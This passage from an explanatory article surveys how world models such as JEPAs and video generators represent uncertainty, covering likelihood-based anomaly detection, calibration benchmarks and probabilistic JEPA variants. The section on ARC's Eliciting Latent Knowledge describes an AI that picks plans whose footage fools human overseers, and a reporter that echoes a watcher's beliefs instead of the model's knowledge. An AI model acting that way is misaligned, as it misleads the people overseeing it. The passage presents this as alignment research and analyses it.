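For example, suppose a representation consists of a cup's position and the brightness of the room, and the goal is (+1, 0). Action 1 actually leads to (−1, 0) and action 2 to (+1, 0), so action 2 is best. The planner picks the action whose prediction is closest to the goal.

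| Model | Prediction for action 1 | Prediction for action 2 | Average squared error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 3) | (+1, 3) | 9 | Action 2 |
| B | (0.1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | 1.21 | Action 1 |

Model A chooses correctly despite a large error in brightness, because the error is the same for both actions. Model B has a much smaller error but chooses the wrong action because it reverses the actions' effects. A shared error can also change the choice, but only if it points in a direction in which the actions differ. For example, if a model puts the cup 3 units too far to the right for both actions, it predicts (2, 0) and (4, 0), and the planner wrongly picks action 1.

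Min and colleagues measured both parts in simulation, where they could try every action sequence from the same starting state. They tested four kinds of model on four tasks, with 256 starting points per task and 300 action sequences per starting point. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the smaller, action-specific part gave a better ranking of the action sequences and a better top 30 than correcting the shared part, even though it left more total error.

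Two of the six combinations used DreamerV3, which trains with reconstruction, so the mismatch between error and usefulness is not limited to JEPAs. None used PLDM, the only one of the four models that trains its own encoder as a JEPA. For PLDM, correcting the action-specific part was clearly better on one of the two measures in three tasks, but never on both. In a separate study of LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks. These results are good evidence that the larger part can matter less, but they don't establish a general rule about which part to correct.

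Squared error can also teach a model to understate what its actions do. Let c be the cosine between the predicted and true differences among actions, where 1 means exactly the right direction and 0 means unrelated. Let g be the size of the predicted differences relative to the true ones. The action-specific error, as a fraction of the size of the true effects, is

$$Q = (1 - c^2) + (g - c)^2$$

If c is 0.3, a model that gets the size right (g = 1) has an error of 1.4. It could lower this to 1 by predicting that all actions have the same result, or to 0.91 by shrinking the predicted effects to 30% of their true size. Both lower the error by hedging, much like predicting a car on the grass between two roads. When Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel's predictor further on PushT with squared error, the predicted effects 20 steps ahead shrank from 71% of their true size to 25%, and their direction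 did not measurably improve. Other training objectives improved predictions of action effects in some tasks, but the researchers could not confirm that any made the robot succeed more often.

In another test, they replaced LeWorldModel's predictions with the representations of the real outcomes, as if the predictor were perfect. The rank correlation between the planner's scores and the true distances from the goal rose from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, and from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT. But in the cube-moving task it stayed near zero for LeWorldModel and the other four kinds of model. Even with no prediction error, distance in representation space was almost no help in identifying which of the 300 candidates brought the cube closest to its goal. Those candidates came from the last round of a search, so they may have been hard to tell apart.

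## Do models that predict observations reveal their ignorance better?

Prediction error in representation space is an unreliable sign of what a model cannot predict, but this counts against JEPAs only if generative models provide a better one. Generative models start with an advantage because they make predictions in the same space as the data, which training cannot change. In a JEPA, a learned encoder determines both what the model predicts and how large its errors appear.

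Predicting observations in a shared space, such as video frames, makes several checks possible. If two models assign probabilities to the same frames, their average scores in bits can be compared, however different the models are inside. An engineer can watch a generated forecast before the outcome is known and notice that it shows the car on the grass. The engineer can also generate many forecasts from one starting point and count how often the car goes left.

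*Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (2026), a blog post by robotics researcher animajumdar, describes other practical benefits of predicting pixels. Predicting future frames is an unambiguous task with standard quality measures, and a separate vision model can filter out unrealistic generated videos. Even so, animajumdar expects JEPAs to become a critical part of robotics within about five years, because predicting pixels over minutes or hours seems very hard and unnecessary.

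### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a model can give a high likelihood to images unlike any in its training data. Likelihood is therefore not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs, even though a model that has learned which images are common should give a low likelihood to unfamiliar ones.

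They trained Glow, which computes the exact density of an image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In a second test, they trained Glow on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the average score in bits per colour or grey value, where a lower score means a higher likelihood.

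| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flags images with low likelihoods would flag the familiar photographs before the house numbers.

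Two other kinds of generative model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, behaved the same way as Glow. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on faces instead, it also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. The problem was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. But a model trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a higher likelihood than house numbers.

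### Simple images and typical sets

The asymmetry suggests that simple images have an advantage. For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap using the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

A simplified example shows how variance can have this effect. Suppose that each of the 3,072 colour values in a training image is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a model has learned this perfectly. Now give it images with half the contrast, so that the standard deviation is 0.5. Their average score is lower by

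$$\frac{1 - 0.5^2}{2 \ln 2} \approx 0.54 \text{ bits per value,}$$

or about 1,660 bits per image. The model has made no mistake, yet it gives the unfamiliar images a far higher likelihood. A uniformly grey image, with every value at 0, gets the highest likelihood of all, although the model would practically never generate one.

Statisticians call the region that contains nearly all the outcomes that occur the typical set. In the example, a training image is almost always between 53 and 58 units from uniform grey. The density is much higher near grey, but that region is so small that hardly any images fall in it.

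*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore tests whether likelihoods are unusually high as well as unusually low. It accepts a batch of N images if their average log-likelihood is close to what the model expects of its own data:

$$\left|\, H + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n) \,\right| \le \epsilon$$

H is the entropy of the data and ε is a chosen tolerance. The low-contrast images would correctly fail this test. But when Glow was trained on faces and tested on CIFAR images, the likelihoods of the two sets overlapped heavily. The likelihoods of the CIFAR images were even closer to the expected value than those of new faces, so no threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR images.

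Another explanation is that likelihood mostly reflects low-level features, such as smoothness and texture, and very little of what the image shows. The pedestrian at the fork likewise accounted for only 0.08 of 11.08 bits. Serrà and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for this imbalance by subtracting each image's size after ordinary file compression, since simple images compress to small files. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists this among several corrections to likelihood and objects that all of them reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers.

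### Would a perfect density be enough?

Better models might seem to be the answer, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density does not determine which inputs are anomalous. They start from the principle that an anomaly should remain one when someone describes the same data in a different, fully reversible way. Density violates this principle. If z = f(x) is a new description of a single number x, the density becomes

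$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

For example, suppose a pixel's brightness x ranges from 0 to 1 with probability density 2x, so brighter pixels are more common. One file format stores x, another stores x², and a third stores x⁴.

| Stored value | Density of a dark pixel (x = 0.1) | Density of a bright pixel (x = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

All three formats contain the same information, but the dark pixel looks unusual in the first, neither pixel does in the second, and the bright pixel does in the third. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable description can give the points any ranking. The typicality test has the same weakness, because some descriptions make the density equal everywhere. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a detector needs explicit assumptions about what counts as an anomaly.

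Their argument concerns continuous data. Digital images have a finite number of possible values, and renaming those values does not change their probabilities. But engineers still choose how finely a camera divides dark and bright tones, and this choice affects how much probability each stored value gets. Pixel space is therefore not neutral, even though it does not depend on the model.

Likelihoods can still be used to compare models. If two models score the same image, changing how the image is described divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Likelihood can therefore show which of two models predicts traffic better, even when it cannot show whether a particular clip is strange. The errors of two JEPAs with different encoders have no such shared factor, so they cannot be compared in this way.

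### What newer models changed

The problem persists across several generations of models. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, and it still gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models usually detect unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that making a simple model fit its training data less well steadily improved detection. It also reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a type of network common in video generators, can "fail catastrophically" at this task.

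Some researchers now use generative models for detection without relying on the raw likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) runs a model backwards to turn an image into noise, then tests whether the result looks like ordinary random noise.

Ding and colleagues instead computed the likelihood in representation space. They passed ImageNet photographs through a frozen encoder, trained a small diffusion model on the representations, and tested it on four sets of unfamiliar images. AUROC measures detection as the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

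| Encoder | How it was trained | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Mainly by matching representations | 93.2% |
| DINO | By matching representations | 87.2% |
| MAE | By filling in hidden pixels | 63.8% |

The comparison between DINO and MAE is the most informative, because they have the same architecture and training photographs. On iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, MAE scored 41%, which is worse than guessing. Learning to predict pixels therefore did not make unfamiliar images easier to recognise as unfamiliar from the encoder's representations. Likelihood contributed little here, since measuring the distance to the nearest training representations worked about as well for DINOv2 (93.1%). Neither method can respond to a feature that the encoder has dropped.

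### Most video models do not report a likelihood

So far, the models in this comparison have at least provided a likelihood, but many current video generators do not. Most are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, the system takes the compressed code $x_0$ of a real clip and mixes it with random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

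The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the mixture, which is almost pure signal when $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 1 and almost pure noise when it is near 0. A network is trained to estimate the noise by minimizing the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. To generate a video, the system starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

This loss is an average squared distance, not the probability of a clip. With suitable weights for the noise levels, it gives a bound on the likelihood, but developers often choose other weights because they produce better-looking results. Ding and colleagues point out that a near-exact likelihood is available for some diffusion models. Calculating it involves treating noise removal as a continuous flow and adding up how much the flow stretches or compresses space. This takes extra computation, and users of a commercial service usually receive only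 the finished video.

Even when a latent diffusion model's density can be calculated, it is the density of the compressed code, not of the frames. The scale of that density depends on the encoder, as the scale of a JEPA's error does. But unlike a JEPA's encoder, the diffusion model's encoder was trained to support reconstruction.

### Which errors can a viewer see?

Even when a video model provides no likelihood, people can still inspect its videos. According to animajumdar, all robotics video models generate videos in which objects duplicate, appear from nowhere, vanish or change shape, sometimes after another object has hidden them. A viewer can often catch these errors without knowing the real outcome, because the video contradicts itself or basic physics.

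Other errors leave no visible flaw. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and studied how it went wrong. They describe three kinds of hallucination, their term for predictions that look plausible but are false:

- The encoder and decoder can redraw an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from training.
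- The model can ignore the robot's action and show a smooth, believable movement that does not follow from it.
- A long prediction can drift into impossible events, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

Someone who saw only the generated video would probably notice the jumping ball but not the redrawn maze, which looks like any other maze. A viewer who also has the real frame can compare the two and see the maze error before the model has predicted anything. This is an advantage over a JEPA without a decoder, which produces no picture of the present to compare. To notice that the model ignored an action, the viewer has to know what the action was.

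Hansen and Wang also developed three warning signals that need neither labels nor the real outcome. The first turns a predicted representation into a frame, encodes that frame again and measures how much the representation changes. The second measures how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of noise removal, and the third measures how much predictions differ when only the random noise changes. All three rose with movement in the scene, so the researchers divided each by the amount of movement.

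On about 9,000 new sequences from the training tasks, each corrected signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with the quality of the predicted video. That is a strong result for a warning available in advance, but it comes from one fairly small model and simulations without sensor noise. The first signal might also miss a maze that the model has redrawn very cleanly, because a typical training maze should change little when encoded again.

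Automatic inspection of videos often relies on learned representations too. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to score each eight-frame piece of generated video for hallucination. The training scores compare generated and recorded video on four measures, including similarity in the representation space of DINOv3, an image encoder. That measure can miss whatever DINOv3 omits, even though the system being scored predicts pixels.

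### Thirty-two videos of the same fork

A video can also look flawless when the model gives the possible outcomes the wrong probabilities. If a model always shows the car going left, each clip looks fine, and the error appears only over many clips. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video models for this problem. The researchers work at Odyssey, a company that develops world models.

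The researchers chose nine scenes whose outcomes have known odds, including a ball at a symmetrical fork, a person at a T-junction, and a die. Each model generated 32 videos per scene from the same first frame and prompt, with only the random seed changed. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, identified the outcome of each video. It agreed with human judges on 93.8% of the videos the judges checked.

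The researchers compared the observed shares $\hat p_i$ with the true probabilities $p_i$ by the total variation distance, which is the fraction of probability in the wrong place:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|$$

| Model | Ball at fork | Person at T-junction | Die |
|---|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
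| SeeDance-2.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| WAN-2.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Veo scored 0.50 at the T-junction because the person turned the same way in all 32 videos, and 0.83 with the die because every throw landed on the same face. HappyHorse split the balls at the fork perfectly but was nearly as bad as Veo with the die, so good calibration in one scene is little evidence of good calibration in another. Even a perfect model would usually score somewhat above zero by chance, and it always would with the die, because 32 throws cannot divide evenly among six faces.

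Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos to test, 28 were significantly miscalibrated. The other 16 are inconclusive, because 32 videos are enough to detect only large errors. Some videos were unusable because their outcome was unclear. On a photorealistic Galton board, where a ball bounces down through rows of pegs, only one of Veo's 32 videos was usable, and extra balls appeared in at least one of the unusable videos.

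The most common fault was too little variety in the outcomes. One cause may be guidance, a setting that makes a video follow its prompt more closely. In the one model that let users adjust it, weaker guidance made the outcomes more varied but also produced more unusable videos. How often each outcome appears in the samples therefore depends partly on how someone runs the model, as well as on what it learned.

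The video models did badly on this test, but outsiders could run it without access to the models' internals. Nobody could run it on a JEPA that returns one representation per context and action, because there would be no set of outcomes to count. The test has limits as a safety check, though. If a pedestrian steps out in 1 clip in 100, a perfectly calibrated model has a 72% chance of showing none in 32 videos, and it takes about 300 videos to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The tester also needs to know the true odds, which are harder to establish for a street than for a die.

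### Asking a video model how confident it is

There would be less need to count outcomes if the model also output an estimate of its uncertainty. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, says that existing video models lack this ability, but researchers at Princeton have proposed two ways to add it.

The first method, S-QUBED, comes from *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) and applies to text-to-video models. Given a vague prompt such as "a cat doing something", a language model writes ten more specific versions, and the video model makes ten videos of each. Other networks turn the prompts and videos into representations, and S-QUBED estimates the entropy of each group from how widely its representations are spread. It counts the spread among the specific prompts as aleatoric uncertainty and the spread among videos of the same specific prompt as epistemic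 uncertainty.

The researchers tested calibration by checking whether accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. They measured accuracy by the similarity between generated and real videos according to CLIP, a network that relates images to text. The rank correlation was negative on both datasets, with a significance level of 99% on Panda-70M and 89.9% on VidGen-1M, the latter short of the customary 95%. These percentages reflect the strength of the evidence that a correlation exists, not how large it is. Finding a correlation is also a weaker test of calibration than checking whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

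S-QUBED's division of uncertainty into two kinds is doubtful. A perfect model of the fork would produce both left and right turns from the same specific prompt, and S-QUBED would count this as ignorance. S-QUBED can also miss real ignorance. In the paper's example, a model asked for "Jeff Einstein" shows Albert Einstein. If all ten videos show him, they agree, so the estimated uncertainty is low.

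There is a mathematical problem too. For a prompt ℓ, a specific version Z and a video V, the paper states that

$$h(V \mid \ell) = h(V \mid Z) + h(Z \mid \ell)$$

By the chain rule, the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the video and the prompt together, which can be larger than the uncertainty about the video alone. For example, suppose the language model writes "a napping cat" or "a sleeping cat" with equal probability, and both lead to the same distribution of videos. The choice of words then adds 1 bit to the right-hand side and nothing to the left.

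The second method, C3, reports confidence for each small part of a video. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, attach a small network to a video model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. The small network reads the model's internal features and estimates the probability q that each piece of the compressed video is accurate, meaning that its error is below a chosen threshold. One version trains this network with the Brier score, $(q - y)^2$, where y is 1 if the piece is accurate and 0 if not. If 70% of such pieces are accurate, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so training favours the true probability.

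To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into 20 groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its pieces that were accurate. On DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, the average gap was 7 percentage points and the largest was 17. C3 also turns its estimates into a heat map over the video, which an operator could use as a warning. In one example, the map marked a nonexistent green object in the robot's gripper, and in another it marked a carrot that had suddenly appeared.

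However, the confidence estimates were only weakly related to the size of the error. The correlation was −0.37 for a version with one fixed threshold. For a version that accepts any threshold, it was −0.17 on one dataset and −0.15 on DROID. A system can be well calibrated on average and still do little to identify the worst predictions, like the forecaster who gives 30% at every fork. Disagreement among repeated videos tracked the error slightly better than C3 did (an absolute correlation of 0.42 against 0.36), but generating several videos takes much more computation.

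The researchers also tested C3 on 50 recordings from a real robot, with new lighting, clutter and unfamiliar objects. They report that calibration worsened only slightly, although the theoretical guarantee covers only data like the training data.

C3 defines accuracy and estimates confidence in the model's compressed representation space, so it needs pixels only to display the result. For models that predict representations, such as DINO-WM, *MEND* (2026) proposes a confidence signal that needs no accuracy labels.

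### The diamond that is still on camera

Suppose a generative model passed every test, with perfectly calibrated probabilities and no invented objects. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center (ARC) report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains how such a model's output could still omit the most important fact.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will record after a proposed series of actions. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Suppose that under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor forecasts every frame correctly, and every frame shows a diamond, so comparing the forecast with the recording reveals no error.

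Even when the model's score on the footage is the best possible, the footage may leave a full bit of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. Better calibration cannot remove this uncertainty, because the model does not have to predict whether the diamond is there.

The predictor may still represent the theft internally, since working out what the thief will do helps it predict the footage. ARC asks how to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor has represented. The obvious method is to train it on cases where people know the right answer. But a reporter could do equally well on those cases by reading the diamond's location from the predictor's internal state or by working out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two approaches give different answers only when the footage is misleading, which is when the answer matters most.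 ARC examined many ways to favour reporters that read the internal state and described cases in which each could fail.

A JEPA has this problem too, and a decoder would not solve it, because it would only draw the picture of the diamond. The JEPA's encoder may also have dropped the information about the diamond altogether. Training a model to predict observations puts some pressure on it to track the diamond if the diamond's absence will affect later frames, for instance when a guard opens the vault the next day. That pressure can be too weak in practice. For example, the linear probe that Hristov and colleagues trained on VideoMAE 2, which predicts pixels, did no better than chance at telling possible events from impossible ones.

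If the information is still there, a probe might recover it, but the probe's training examples have the same problem as the reporter's. In every vault that people have labelled correctly by watching the footage, "the diamond is present" and "the diamond is visible on camera" are either both true or both false, so a probe can learn to detect whether the diamond is visible and appear to have learned whether it is present.

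## Can a model state its uncertainty in representation space?

A tester can estimate a video model's uncertainty by counting how often it predicts that the car will go left. This doesn't work for a standard JEPA, which gives only one representation for each context and action. Several researchers have proposed making the predictor output a probability distribution over representations instead. This would answer Friston's complaint about V-JEPA without requiring the model to predict details such as individual leaves.

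An ordinary JEPA is a limiting case of such a model. *VJEPA*, a probabilistic design distinct from Meta's V-JEPA, points out that minimising squared distance is equivalent to fitting a bell curve of fixed width around each prediction. The width is the same at a fork as on a straight road, so it gives a planner no information. The newer designs let the width depend on the situation or replace the single bell curve with a more flexible shape.

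### Why the shape matters

In the version of the fork where both turns are equally likely, the encoder puts cars on the left road near −1 and cars on the right road near +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The best single Gaussian for these outcomes has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its density is 0.40 on the grass between the roads and 0.24 on either road, so the grass is the most likely place for the car under this Gaussian. About 70% of its samples are more than 0.3 from both roads, where real cars almost never are.

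A mixture of two Gaussians, one on each road and each with a weight of 0.5, has a density of 2.0 on each road and nearly zero on the grass. Its average score is 2.3 bits better.

The single Gaussian would still pass a common calibration check, because its variance matches the average squared distance between its mean and the real outcomes. It fails a stricter check of its central 50% interval, which runs from about −0.68 to 0.68 and should contain half the cars but contains almost none. A report that a model is "calibrated" therefore means little unless it names the check used.

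### Predicting a mean and a spread

VJEPA changes an ordinary JEPA in two places. The target encoder turns the observation y into a Gaussian $q(s_y|y)$ instead of a single list of numbers, and training draws a sample $s_y$ from it. The predictor outputs a distribution $p(s_y|s_x)$, for example a mean and a variance for each component. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_y|s_x)\right] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_y|y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

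The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. Here the KL term penalizes the target encoder's output for differing from a standard normal distribution, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

The average Gaussian negative log-likelihood is lowest when the stated variance matches the actual variance of the outcomes. If the outcomes have a variance of 1 around the predicted mean, stating a variance of 1 gives an average loss of 0.50, leaving out a constant. Stating 0.25 gives 1.31, because errors are penalized much more heavily, and stating 4 gives 0.82.

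A model's stated uncertainty doesn't always affect a plan. VJEPA includes a proof that if the distribution is Gaussian, the cost is quadratic and the variance is the same for every action, a planner can use the mean alone. The variance matters when it differs between actions. Suppose the goal is 0, action A has a predicted mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and action B has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. A planner that used only the means would choose A, but the expected squared distance from the goal is 1 for A and 0.29 for B.

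The paper's experiment is a version of the "noisy television" problem, in which a large but irrelevant source of variation interferes with a model's learning. Each observation has 20 numbers that mix a four-number signal, which rotates steadily, with a distractor that drifts at random. The experiment multiplies the distractor by a scale from 0 to 8. All five models are linear and have representations of four numbers, so a model that uses part of its representation for the distractor loses part of the signal. The table gives the $R^2$ with which a linear probe recovered the signal on test data.

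| Model | No distractor | Scale 4 | Scale 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs the current observation | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.499 |
| Predicts the next observation | 0.999 | 0.756 | 0.578 |
| JEPA | 0.930 | 0.999 | 0.930 |
| VJEPA | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.870 |
| BJEPA | 0.981 | 0.899 | 0.841 |

This supports LeCun's argument for leaving observations out of the loss, but it doesn't support adding a distribution, since the plain JEPA did better than VJEPA at the highest scale. The JEPA row may contain a copying error, because its training and test figures are identical to three decimals at scales 0 and 8.

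More importantly, the test didn't check whether VJEPA's stated spread matched its errors. It only measured what information the models kept. The paper acknowledges that calibration depends on β, which sets the strength of the pull towards the bell curve. Too strong a pull collapses the representation, and too weak a pull leaves the variance estimates uncalibrated. The paper also says that VJEPA's single Gaussian may average "left" and "right", and suggests replacing it with a mixture or diffusion model.

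### When the distribution includes a goal

BJEPA, the Bayesian extension in the same paper, multiplies the predicted distribution by a second one that describes a goal or constraint. When both are Gaussian, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add up:

$$\frac{1}{v_{\text{combined}}} = \frac{1}{v_{\text{dynamics}}} + \frac{1}{v_{\text{goal}}}$$

This lets an engineer swap in a new goal without retraining the model of the world, but it makes the variance of the combined distribution hard to interpret. At the original fork, with 70% of cars going left, the best single Gaussian has a mean of −0.4 and a variance of 0.84. If the goal is the right-hand road, with a mean of +1 and a variance of 0.1, the combined distribution has a mean of 0.85 and a variance of 0.09. That is a reasonable target for a car the planner controls, but a badly overconfident forecast of someone else's car, because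 the variance fell without any new evidence about where that car will go. To measure the model's uncertainty, an engineer should therefore use the predicted distribution before combining it with the goal.

### One bell curve or several

Huang, who also wrote VJEPA, models the context and target representations jointly. In the simplest version, all pairs $(s_x, s_y)$ come from one large Gaussian. The prediction for a given context then follows from a standard formula, and its variance is

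$$C_{yy} - C_{yx}C_{xx}^{-1}C_{xy}$$

where the C's are blocks of the covariance matrix. The context $s_x$ does not appear in this formula, so the stated variance is the same for every input, as Huang notes.

In the two-fork example from the discussion of squared error, nobody signals at the first fork and every driver signals at the second. The context is 0 at the first fork and −1 or +1 at the second, depending on the indicator, and both forks are equally common. The formula gives a variance of 1 − 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5 everywhere. The true variance is 1 at the first fork and 0 at the second, so the model's uncertainty is right on average but wrong at both forks. The model's variance also could never change a plan with a quadratic cost, because it is the same for every action.

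Huang's extension uses a mixture. In one variant, a network takes the context as input and outputs a weight, a mean and a covariance for each of several Gaussians. At the fork, it could place a weight of 0.7 at −1 and 0.3 at +1, which provides the information needed for planning.

Huang compared six models on artificial data. Each context is a number between −1 and 1, and its target lies on one of three curves, chosen at random. Huang used two sets of curves, with 3,000 training pairs for each. The plain JEPA's predictions fell between the curves. A single Gaussian whose mean could follow a curve covered all three with one wide band. Huang reports that the mixture models recovered the branching structure.

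These tests are good evidence about shape, but the models worked directly on the context and target numbers, without an encoder, so the tests cannot show whether a trained encoder would keep the branches apart. Finding three curves also does not show calibration, which would require the probability assigned to each curve to match how often the target falls on it. One mixture model was given the number of components, three, in advance. Another variant finds the number itself, which matters for street scenes, where the number of possible futures is unknown.

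### Giving the latent variable probabilities

LeCun's blueprint instead put the 70/30 split in a latent variable, z. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) does the same in S-JEPA, a model that fills in hidden parts of still images. Its z is a list of 128 random numbers.

Two small networks produce distributions over z. The prior network reads only the context. The posterior network also reads the target's representation, so it can use z to pass information about the answer to the predictor. During training, the system samples z from the posterior and minimises

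$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s_y - g(s_x, z)\|^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|s_x, s_y)\,\|\,p(z|s_x)\big)$$

where g is the predictor, q the posterior and p the prior. After training, the posterior network is no longer needed, and each z drawn from the prior gives one possible completion.

The KL term penalizes the information that z carries, as LeCun's R(z) was meant to. Suppose the predictor outputs the left road when the first number in z is below 0.52, which has a probability of 70% under a standard bell curve, and the right road otherwise. The penalty is then at least 0.36 for signalling "left" and at least 1.20 for signalling "right", the negative logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3. S-JEPA can therefore predict two separate roads even though its prior over z is a single bell curve.

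However, the penalty on information in z can remove the stated uncertainty. At the 70/30 fork, knowing the turn reduces the predictor's average squared error by 0.84, and signalling it adds at least 0.61β to the loss. If β is 0.1, signalling the turn lowers the total loss substantially. But suppose the encoder codes the roads as −0.1 and +0.1. The reduction in error shrinks to 0.0084, while the penalty is still about 0.06, so the loss is lower if the predictor ignores z. Every sample is then −0.04, with no spread, although the representation still separates the two roads. The formula treats the remaining variation as fixed background noise, which the samples don't include.

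Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained S-JEPA on ImageNet, and the added randomness did not harm the encoder. A linear probe classified images with 78.3% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for I-JEPA at the same size. However, these are single runs, and I-JEPA was better at telling species apart (48.4% against 44.3%).

To measure uncertainty, they drew 50 values of z for an image and computed the variance of the predicted representation at each patch. Each z applies to the whole image, which they name as a limitation, but it can affect some patches more than others. Across patches pooled from all images, the variance had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the prediction error. Within individual images, the correlation averaged only 0.16 and was positive in 76% of them. The variance maps are therefore somewhat useful for finding hard images but poor at showing which part of an image the model predicted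 wrongly.

This is also the only one of the four designs whose experiments, as described here, measured calibration. The predictions were overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.18, where 0 is perfect. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence may come from the background noise that the samples leave out, which fits the example above. Multiplying all the spreads by one number lowered the error to 0.07, but this cannot help an operator find the worst predictions, because it leaves the order of the spreads unchanged.

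### Bringing reconstruction back

Gögl and Yau (2026), in *Var-JEPA*, argue that the divide between JEPAs and generative models is mostly rhetorical. They ask which probabilistic model would have the encoders and predictor of a JEPA as its natural parts, and arrive at one that also has decoders. Its loss has five terms, which they can weight separately:

- the error in reconstructing the context x from its representation
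- the error in reconstructing the target y from its representation
- a KL term that keeps the context's representation near a standard bell curve
- a similar KL term for the latent variable z
- a KL term between the target's representation as inferred with y visible and as predicted without it.

When the terms are weighted equally, their sum is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the observations. Var-JEPA is a generative model by the definition used here, so it gives up the main attraction of a JEPA. But it gains a score that accounts for what the representation omits.

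Gögl and Yau tested it on tabular data, where the model predicts the representations of hidden columns. They then trained ordinary classifiers on the representations and measured accuracy after discarding the rows with the most uncertain representations. This procedure, called selective prediction, imitates a system that hands difficult cases to a person. The table gives the accuracy on the remaining rows for four of the combinations.

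| Dataset and classifier | All rows | 10% discarded | 20% discarded | 50% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data), small neural network | 85.2% | 86.5% | 88.3% | 92.1% |
| Credit card default, small neural network | 81.8% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Electricity prices, XGBoost | 88.8% | 89.0% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Covertype (forest types), AutoInt | 75.2% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 74.9% |

The uncertainty is clearly informative on the census data. The classifier was wrong on 7.9% of the rows in the confident half, which implies an error rate of about 21.7% in the other half. Discarding the uncertain half barely helped on the electricity data, and on Covertype it made two of the six classifiers slightly worse.

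Selective prediction tests whether the uncertainties are in the right order, not whether they are the right size. If every uncertainty were ten times too small, the test would discard the same rows and give the same accuracies. The uncertainty also comes from the spread that the encoder assigns to a row, so it is closer to a measure of how ambiguous the row is than of whether the future could go several ways. In two further tests, on simulated data and corrupted images of digits, the uncertainty was higher for inputs that the researchers had made more ambiguous.

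### Ensembles and missing data

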